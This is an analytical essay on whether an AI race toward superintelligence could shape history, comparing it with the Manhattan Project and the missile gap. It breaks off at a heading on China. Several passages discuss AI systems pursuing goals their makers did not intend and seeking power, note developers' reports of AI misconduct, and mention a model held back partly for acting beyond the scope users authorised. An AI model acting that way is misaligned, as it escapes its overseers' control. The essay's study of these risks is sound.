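# Whether a race toward superintelligence could define history, and what would follow

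## The claim and its terms

A race toward superintelligence is a competition among companies or states to be the first to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. Accounts of such a race usually feature American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and the governments of the United States and China. Those who take the prospect most seriously think it could determine the course of history, because the winner might come to dominate the world, rivals might fight to prevent that, or people might lose control of the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a case of this kind and concludes that the United States should avoid provoking a race. By contrast, a commission that advises the US Congress called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to human-level AI first.

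A good part of the disagreement turns on what the words mean.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does only one kind of work. The definition of AGI leaves several questions open, including how many tasks count as "most" and whose performance sets the standard. Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans, a much higher standard than the average office worker.

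People who disagree about whether AGI exists are therefore often disagreeing about what the term means. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that it had already arrived, and Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI was clear. Yet the 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 estimated that AI would not have an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks until 2047, though Rendall and colleagues note that estimated dates have since moved a good deal earlier. Both could be right, since handling almost any subject competently is a lower standard than outperforming people at nearly everything.

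Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. "Greatly" is not quantified, but the political scientist James Fearon raises a more basic objection. He asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss the danger on Fearon's grounds, but it does not fully answer his objection. One can say what a superintelligence would be better at without having much idea what it would do, and forecasts of its behavior are shakier than the definition suggests.

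The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

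In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He also argued that rivalry would keep even fearful governments pursuing it, because the economic and military advantage was so compelling that a ban would only ensure that somebody else developed it first.

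The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzed these speculations systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014), which supplied the definition now in common use. He asked how fast the transition to superintelligence might happen, whether the first project to complete it could gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chose to), and how competition would affect developers' caution. He also argued that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very capable machine need not be benevolent.

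Existing systems are superhuman in places, but the definition requires this in virtually all domains. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models that the company released on 9 November answered two unsolved questions about black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Those are a developer's claims about its own product, but outsiders have checked a bigger result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. A day later the organisations behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge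 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the argument. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its own safety framework, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mathematics is unusual, however, in that a computer can check the answer. On a test of ordinary computer use, GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2, scored 72.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

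American officials have begun to use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "super intelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law permits. The order's text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning as the old one in federal law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in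 pursuit of objectives that people give it, which includes spam filters.

The order also called for a proposed new statutory definition within 60 days, and the campaign has continued since. Late in November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) found neither the commission nor the White House ready with details. Before the order, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had pointed out that Trump was borrowing an existing term of art. Good, Vinge and Bostrom used the term in a narrower sense that excludes software such as spam filters, as do the people who now argue over a race. Readers of American government documents from after September 2026 have to check which meaning applies.

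### Race and frontier developer

In a race, each side speeds up and accepts more risk because it fears that the other will get there first. This fear separates a race from ordinary competition, in which firms hurry because customers will pay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. But OpenAI had also held back the previous version, GPT-6.1, in part because it fell short at staying within the scope that users had authorised, and had briefly paused the training of its most capable systems. A company that does this is not, at that moment, accepting more risk to move faster. Intense rivalry is therefore weak evidence of a race in the strict sense, and one has to look at how the rivals handle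 safety under pressure from each other.

Many writers use the word more loosely, for any contest over leadership in AI. Some reject it. The researcher Katja Grace argued in 2023 that AI is not an arms race, because in an arms race somebody can win, whereas here the winner may be the AI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, titled an essay on the rhetoric of the AI race "The most dangerous fiction". Grace's objection is about the prize, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's is about whether a race is happening. One can accept either objection without the other, since two governments may well race for a prize that does not exist.

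A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The label is relative, so a firm can lose it without its models getting any worse. Legislators want a fixed threshold and tend to base it on computing power. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations. Such a threshold covers more firms every year as computing gets cheaper, and it misses a company that achieves the same results with less computing.

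### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The question involves two claims that need different evidence. The first is that superintelligence would transform the world no matter who built it or how slowly. The second is that racing to build it would change what kind of transformed world people end up with.

More than half of respondents to the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological development would become more than ten times faster within five years. If they are right, the first claim looks strong, but it would still be unclear whether it matters which company develops such AI, or whether it does so in 2030 or 2050. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the consequences of advanced AI, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI "without collectively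 agreeing to slow down". That condition makes the pace depend partly on what competitors choose, so the forecast bears on both claims.

To separate the effects of superintelligence from those of the race, suppose that one cautious laboratory with no rivals builds it over forty years. Work, science and government would still change enormously. The laboratory might still build something it could not control, and it might also gain more power than anyone should have. Anything that would also happen in that world is an effect of superintelligence, so critics of racing cannot blame it on the race. The race can change who has the system first, how much its builders test it before they rely on it, how long everyone else has to adapt, and whether states fight before anyone has finished.

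States could also fight over a superintelligence that nobody ever builds. Rendall and colleagues observe that fears of a disarming first strike, even unjustified ones, might make governments quick to attack in a crisis. It is therefore consistent to think that superintelligence is impossible but the race toward it is dangerous, or that superintelligence is inevitable and overwhelming but the race matters little.

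The confusion matters in practice because advocates of speed often argue that we must have the technology first because it will change everything. Enormous stakes favour haste only if coming first improves the outcome by more than haste worsens it. Whether it does is a question about the second claim, which evidence for the first cannot answer.

### The argument as a chain

Put in order, the argument that a race could settle history has five steps.

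1. Rivals race, each for fear of the other.
2. AI speeds up the research that improves AI.
3. The leader's advantage over everyone else grows.
4. One side dominates, or the rivals go to war, or people lose control of the AI.
5. The result lasts.

Sceptics rarely reject this whole argument; most dispute a particular step. Some deny that two countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues, though alarmed, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that an American sprint would probably change that.

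The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. He argues that good ideas tend to get harder to find, so each round of improvement may take more effort than the last and an intelligence explosion may never happen. Rendall and colleagues, who take the feedback loop seriously, list his paper among what may be the strongest opposing work.

Research could speed up without increasing the leader's advantage. Spies might pass the leader's methods to the follower, and some analysts maintain that any lead would then be short-lived. Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre point to a different limit, which is that even the most brilliant idea must still pass through procurement, production and everyday practice. A six-month lead in a laboratory might therefore give an army or an economy very little advantage.

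Each of the three outcomes in the fourth step has its own critics. On dominance, Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missile launchers against methods of attack that even a superintelligence would struggle to perfect. A country that lost the race but kept its nuclear deterrent would be hard to dictate to. On war, Rendall and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine China or the United States, both nuclear powers, attacking the other over activity that looks harmless from outside, but they add that plain evidence of an intelligence explosion could change that.

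The question about loss of control is whether AI would come to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and seek power to achieve them. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that this poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none. Systems have become far more capable since then, and developers have reported more misconduct by them, so her review describes only the evidence available at the time.

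The last step is open to the objection that every dominant power so far has eventually lost its position. A sceptic can accept that superintelligence would make one country supreme and still expect that supremacy to end. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how the technology would change the ways power usually declines.

These objections weaken some predictions more than others, because the outcomes depend on different steps. Lasting dominance, as the argument usually runs, needs every step. War needs fewer, since a government may strike because it expects a rival's lead to grow, even if that lead would have come to nothing. Loss of control does not require anyone to be ahead, since two evenly matched companies that both skimp on testing could each release a system that neither can correct. If the critics are right that espionage keeps leads from lasting, the prediction of dominance would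 be in serious trouble, but the prediction of lost control would be almost unaffected. The fifth step, permanence, also needs more support for some outcomes than for others. Human extinction would clearly be permanent, but those who predict lasting dominance still have to show that a victorious government would keep its power.

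## How to tell whether a race defined history: the case of the atomic bomb

Permanence alone cannot show that a race defined history, because a permanent change can matter little, and even an enormous change might have happened anyway. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill proposed judging an event's long-run importance by how large a change it brings (significance), how long the change lasts (persistence), and whether things would have turned out differently without the event (contingency).

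### The three tests

Significance is the average good or harm a state of affairs does while it exists, and persistence is how long it exists. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) multiplies the two to get the total value of that state of affairs. Contingency concerns how much of that total the event is responsible for, which depends on what would have happened otherwise.

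Contingency is a matter of degree. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, a reader's guide to the book, measures it by how much of the time the same state of affairs would have existed anyway. If an invention stays in use for a thousand years, but somebody else would have made it ten years later without its inventor, the inventor gets credit for ten years in a thousand, or 1%.

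MacAskill's example is the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo that died out about 12,000 years ago after people hunted them. Their extinction will last as long as the universe does, but he guesses that it was not very contingent, because if one group of hunters had spared the last of them, another would probably have killed them later. The novel *Jane Eyre* was much more contingent, since nobody but Charlotte Brontë would ever have written it.

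These tests are hard to pass. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that MacAskill's book contains no historical example that convincingly meets all three. Its longest discussion is of the abolition of slavery, and Plant doubts that slavery would have survived indefinitely without the early abolitionists. He argues that even if they ended it 300 years sooner, that is a short time for a book that takes a million-year view. But most people would say that something that shaped three centuries defined history, and the tests work on that scale too. His scepticism about contingency is harder to dismiss, because several people often have the same idea at about the same time.

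### A great change without a race

The Industrial Revolution easily passes the first two tests. In the OECD's *The World Economy*, the economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that average world income per head rose by only about 50% between 1000 and 1820, or roughly 0.05% a year, and then more than eightfold by the end of the twentieth century. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014), which builds on Maddison's work, puts the increase after 1820 at tenfold by 2010. Life expectancy at birth was about 24 years in 1000 and had barely risen by 1820, but Maddison put it at 66 around the end of the twentieth century.

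The change was less sudden in Britain, where it began. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that income per head grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and by 0.48% between 1700 and 1870. Income would double in about 530 years at the first rate and about 145 years at the second. Britain pulled ahead of its neighbours mainly because it had fewer and milder periods of decline.

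Nobody had raced to bring this about. Britain had many rivals, but no government tried to industrialise first for fear that another would. It is much harder to tell whether the change was contingent. Broadberry traces it to British prices for labour and other inputs and to the intellectual climate of the Enlightenment. These causes make it unlikely that any one person's decision was essential, but they don't show how much later industrialisation would have begun if Britain had not gone first. Going first did not keep Britain ahead, and by the beginning of the twentieth century the United States had a higher income per head.

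### The race for the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in Britain, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military uses. His silence stopped mattering after December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and published the result. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction, all within about a week, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). The New York Review of Books reports that the German army had a research programme under the physicist Kurt Diebner by August 1939.

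On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. At first it led only to a small, badly run committee. British scientists got ahead of the Americans and sent them a report on how a bomb could work. When no reply came, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to America and found that the committee's head had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed for action, and Roosevelt approved a serious programme on 9 October 1941.

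The Manhattan Project, which grew out of that decision, was enormous. Ord reports that the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Estimates of the project's peak share of GDP differ widely. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* gives 0.4%, while Ord gives about 0.05%. Ord's spending total is more consistent with Belfield's figure, because $1.8 billion over three years is about 0.3% of an economy that then produced roughly $200 billion a year.

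In Germany, by contrast, the army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research. In June the country's leaders decided against a large programme. Belfield lists three reasons. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years. Arms factories needed the same workers and raw materials. And Werner Heisenberg, the programme's principal scientist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Research continued on a modest scale, mostly toward a reactor.

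The Americans did not know this and continued their work. Fermi's team produced the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago that December. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy inside a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German project was making no progress. According to the Nuclear Museum's profile of Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born physicist recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

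Firmer evidence about Germany came in November 1944, when Alsos, the project's scientific intelligence mission in Europe, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had no bomb and were nowhere near one. The mission found only "the skeleton of a research effort", according to the blog post *Champagne & K rations* (2018). Rotblat asked to leave the project. In his own account, which the Nuclear Museum has published, he explained that he had joined because he feared Germany would be first, and that this reason had disappeared. He was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*.

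Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, beginning with the uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it would not surrender its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan never took effect.

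Belfield blames both American lack of interest and Stalin's distrust for the failure of such proposals. The order of steps would have been a serious obstacle even for more willing governments. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to disarm before it could check on other countries. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

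### What the race changed, and what it did not

The atomic bomb clearly meets the test of size. The first one was about a thousand times as destructive as other weapons, and hydrogen bombs multiplied that by another thousand (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, 2014). Nuclear weapons have also lasted, and nine states have them eighty-one years after the first bomb.

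Contingency depends on which change we consider. Nuclear weapons would probably have been developed even without the race. Five major powers had programmes during the war, and once fission was public, any good physicist could have worked out the main idea behind the bomb. Belfield thinks the race brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since a government at peace would have found the expense hard to justify. A decade is about an eighth of the time they have existed so far, and that fraction will shrink the longer they exist.

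Even a decade may be an overestimate. The Manhattan Project spent about 60% of its budget separating the type of uranium that a bomb needs from the much more common type. Ord notes that soon after the war, small Soviet and American teams got centrifuges to do this about fifty times as efficiently as the wartime methods. A government that waited could have built its bomb much more cheaply, and a less serious emergency would have been enough to justify the expense.

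The race had far more influence on who got the bomb first and when. If the American project had finished a year later, the war with Japan would very probably have been over and Hiroshima would not have been bombed. The scientists had set out to build the bomb before Germany did, but it was used on Japan, which nobody had feared would build one. In July 1945 Szilard and about seventy others petitioned for the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

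Belfield goes further and wonders whether international control would have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953. It might have, but the world might also have learned what nuclear weapons do from a later war in which both sides had them, and in much larger numbers. The race clearly changed the circumstances in which the bomb was first used, but it is much less clear that a slower path would have been safer.

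The American monopoly on the bomb fails the test of duration because it lasted only four years. During that time, it did not give the United States control of the world, or even of Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. American control was limited partly because the United States had few bombs, about a dozen in 1947, and the Soviet Union had a very large army in the middle of Europe.

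Restraint was the other part. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), calls American self-restraint in the late 1940s striking. That limits how much the case can prove, since a country that chooses not to dominate leaves open whether it had a decisive strategic advantage. The small stockpile is better evidence against such an advantage, and it is also the part of the story least likely to repeat itself, since copying software is much quicker than enriching uranium. (Whether nuclear deterrence would hold against a country far ahead in AI is a separate question.)

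The American monopoly was short partly because the Soviet Union used stolen American documents and captured German uranium. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, checked his own scientists' results against the documents, according to a recollection in *Notes on Dark Sun*. By his estimate, the uranium that Soviet troops found in defeated Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb. They had raced against a German project that had already stopped, and then badly underestimated the Soviet one.

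By the summer of 1942 only one side was still hurrying, so the race with Germany was over in the strict sense. American behaviour did not change, because a government responds to what it believes about its rival. A one-sided race can therefore be as fast and careless as a real one.

The Americans were not foolish to start, because their fear of a German bomb was reasonable on the evidence they had. By 1939 German scientists had discovered fission and the German army was funding work on it. Belfield's advice to make sure that one is in a race is most useful before a sprint begins. By the time Alsos had proof that Germany had no bomb, the American factories had been built, and only one physicist left the project because of the news.

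By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and if Rotblat remembered correctly, Groves had the Soviet Union in mind before Germany was beaten. That is one man's recollection, published decades later, of a general's remark at dinner, and it doesn't establish government policy. Whether or not he was right, the United States went from a dozen bombs in 1947 to more than 30,000 in the mid-1960s, long after the danger that had justified the first one had vanished. Bureaucratic momentum can't explain all of that growth, because the United States had a real nuclear rival from 1949. But the second race began with weapons, laboratories and suspicions that the first had created.

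### The missile gap

Around 1960 the United States again sped up its nuclear buildup, although the Soviet buildup was barely advancing. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Report, written by a committee advising the president, warned that the United States was falling behind. American intelligence came to expect several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the country unable to retaliate.

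In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force. He had spent several years working on how to survive an attack by hundreds of Soviet missiles. That year, he recalled, a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and Ellsberg concluded that he had been bluffing. If so, the bluff worked against the Soviet Union, because it encouraged the United States, the richer country, to build missiles.

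Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the build-up of long-range missiles forward by about five years. That figure warrants some caution, because by his own chronology the United States was already testing such a missile in June 1957, five months before the Gaither Report. The false alarm enlarged and sped up a programme that already existed. Correcting the mistake did not reduce tensions. In October 1961 the American government announced in a speech that it knew there was no gap, and Belfield says Soviet leaders took this as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, and the Cuban missile crisis followed within a year.

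These two episodes show that well-informed people can be badly wrong about a rival for years, and that the rival may have reasons to keep them wrong. Belfield chose them as warnings, though, so they are not evidence that most races are imaginary. He also mentions cases that point the other way, including the accurate intelligence that may have been behind Britain's battleship-building before the First World War.

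### Where the comparison with AI fails

The US government owned the Manhattan Project and was its only customer, so Roosevelt could in principle have ended the American effort with an order. Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, and Ferguson describes two simultaneous races, one among roughly five firms and one between the United States and China. To end the American AI effort today, a president would have to stop several companies that also fear one another, and would still have no authority over Chinese developers. An intelligence discovery like that of Alsos would also settle less, because evidence that one competitor had stopped would not show whether the rest had.

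Commercial value also makes an AI race harder to stop. Unlike an atomic bomb, a better AI model brings in revenue as soon as people can use it, so a company that pauses loses sales as well as its place in the race. Commercial value makes motives harder to judge from outside, too. A government that discovered a German uranium enrichment plant in 1943 would have known roughly what it was for, but a large data centre may be serving office workers, training a military system, or both. Nuclear technology also had peaceful uses, and the Baruch Plan had to allow for nuclear power while preventing bombs, but AI has far more peaceful uses.

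AI is also far easier to copy than the bomb was. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, which took years. A thief who obtains the files of a trained AI model can run it on computers that already exist. Rivals can also train their own system on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation, without stealing any files. Ferguson reports Anthropic's own estimate that others would match its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, within six to 18 months. On that estimate, an AI monopoly would be shorter than the nuclear one. But rivals would still need enough computing power to use what they had copied, and the estimate holds only if the leader does not extend its lead in the meantime by using its AI to build better AI.

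An AI system, unlike a bomb, can also act on its own, and a very capable one might pursue aims its makers never intended. The essay *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares the competitors to cities hurrying to drag in wooden horses that might hold treasure or enemy agents, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the fear that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which American physicists investigated before the first test with calculations from known physics. There is no comparable calculation for what a superintelligent machine would do, and a developer that falls behind might have been safer if its rivals had slowed down too.

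## Whether companies and states are racing now

A government can race for years against a rival that has already stopped, as the United States did against the German bomb programme. One competitor's behaviour is therefore poor evidence about the other's, and the question of whether an AI race exists needs separate answers for the companies, the American government and the Chinese government.

### What a race would look like

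Fear of a rival can only be inferred from a competitor's behaviour. A competitor that feels it tends to announce that it means to be first, raise its spending when the rival does, and hide its methods and results. A government may also divert people, money and factories from other uses to the project. Any competitor may drop precautions because the rival is close.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence of a race than others. Announcing grand ambitions, matching rivals' investments and guarding trade secrets are weak evidence, because firms in ordinary markets do the same, including announcing ambitions to attract investors. State mobilisation is stronger evidence, though governments also build up industries to create jobs. Giving up caution comes closest to the definition of a race but is the hardest sign to see from outside, because companies rarely disclose that they have skipped a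 test.

### The companies

Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", in a post quoted in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*.

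But the next day, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *The Knock of Superintelligence* (2026), he called this path "not inevitable". He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted every laboratory to devote most of its computing power to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Such restraint would also suit a company that thought it was behind, so the appeal doesn't show that Meta has stopped racing.

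Others are openly working on self-improvement. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI (recursive self-improvement) treadmill". In September the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, allotted about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round to its next models and a "fully self-training system". The same week, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions published a five-stage road map that begins with AI carrying out improvements designed by engineers and ends with AI that keeps refining the methods of improvement. The road map gives no dates. The researchers argued that automating parts of AI research could become a competitive advantage, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without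 human*.

Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, expects AI to match him within a year at the specialised programming he has spent years mastering. In a blog post translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he wrote that if he stopped pushing AI forward, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". This fear of what rivals will do if one slows down defines a race in the strict sense. He also compared Anthropic's controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler's getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu wrote for himself, and DeepSeek has not endorsed the post.

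Spending is a better guide than declarations to whether companies are racing, because it commits money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Chinese companies spend far less. Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to put roughly $70 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026, 15–20% of what it then expected their American counterparts to spend, according to Zee News' *Who Will Be AI's Next Superpower?* (2026). That $70 billion is about a tenth of the later $725 billion figure for the American companies.

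The American companies have raised their budgets together, either because they fear one another or because they all expect the same demand. It would help to see what a company did if its sales fell while its rivals kept building. If it kept spending anyway, it would probably be reacting to its rivals, whereas cutting back would mean it was responding to demand.

The lead in capability also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked OpenAI and Anthropic joint first on its index on 7 September 2026, but by the 29th Anthropic led alone. Anthropic released its next models on 9 November, and OpenAI published the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. When the lead can change within weeks, a company that spends an extra month on testing risks falling behind, though the quick changes do not prove that any company has skipped extra testing for that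 reason.

Many Chinese developers let anyone download their best models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. A company that believed a decisive advantage was within reach would be unlikely to give its model away, so open release is evidence against a Chinese race for dominance. It may still be a sensible way for a trailing company to compete, since free models attract users and make it harder for the leader to charge high prices.

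The companies have a mixed record on caution. OpenAI held back one model and Meta delayed another for months. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls the phrase "incredibly hollow". Even if it is, the appeal is evidence of a race. Any of these men could slow his own company without asking the others, so an appeal to slow down together makes most sense if each expects a rival to overtake him when he slows down alone.

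### The United States government

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, in a recommendation quoted by Rendall and colleagues. But the commission can only make recommendations, and no public evidence suggests that the government has begun such a programme.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might run such a project, treats the recommendation as part of a growing demand for deeper official involvement. It discusses ownership, funding and counterintelligence, and asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. This is a judgement that no one can check. If it is correct, the United States lacks the security that was one of the most basic features of the wartime bomb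 project, which the army ran behind fences.

In *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan of July 2025, the White House seeks "global dominance" in AI by loosening regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. The plan describes the benefits of winning mainly as economic and military strength and the power to set technical standards. A country could gain all of these without building a superintelligence, or lose them to a rival whose models were slightly worse but much more widely used.

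Trump's own statements are more emphatic. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that the country had to manage carefully. Since Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, the speech shows only that he wants to lead in AI.

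When the laboratories called for a coordinated slowdown, he answered, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way," as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. A head of government was turning down a precaution because a rival might catch up, which comes closer to the strict definition of a race than anything else American officials have said in public.

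Mobilisation has not kept up with the rhetoric. Gizmodo reported that in October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The name alone doesn't show whether the body will build anything, supervise companies or mainly coordinate policy. According to Transformer, the Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget, more than double the figure for 2021. The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is about 400 times the 2024 request.

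The US government has done more to slow China than to speed up American AI development. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Transformer, officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first could gain lasting dominance. Those beliefs would give a government good reason to deny its rival the chips. The export restrictions are the strongest sign from before 2025 that the United States was racing.

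Trump then loosened it. In December 2025 he announced that his administration would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. "This decision is nuts," said Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defends the sales on the ground that the critics' fears depend on superintelligence being close, while progress appeared to have levelled off. Later events have undercut the claim about progress, but the point about timing still holds, since someone who expected superintelligence within a few years would be unlikely to sell a rival the chips to build it.

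Supporters of the sales had a different race in mind, over whose chips the world relies on. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the United States would lose it if his company could not sell to China. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* points out that he also described Chinese chips as good enough to train a leading model, and Nvidia's as so much better that Chinese companies wanted to buy them. Nvidia has less of a market to lose if Chinese chips are that good, and the sales help China more if Nvidia's are much better.

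American policy has since changed direction again, for the second time in about a year. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a November 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation were already slowing Chinese developers. It describes the earlier policy of letting Chinese companies use advanced chips in data centres outside China as a deliberate compromise that kept them from turning to Chinese chipmakers. Officials and companies on each side of the dispute claim to be helping the United States win.

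### China

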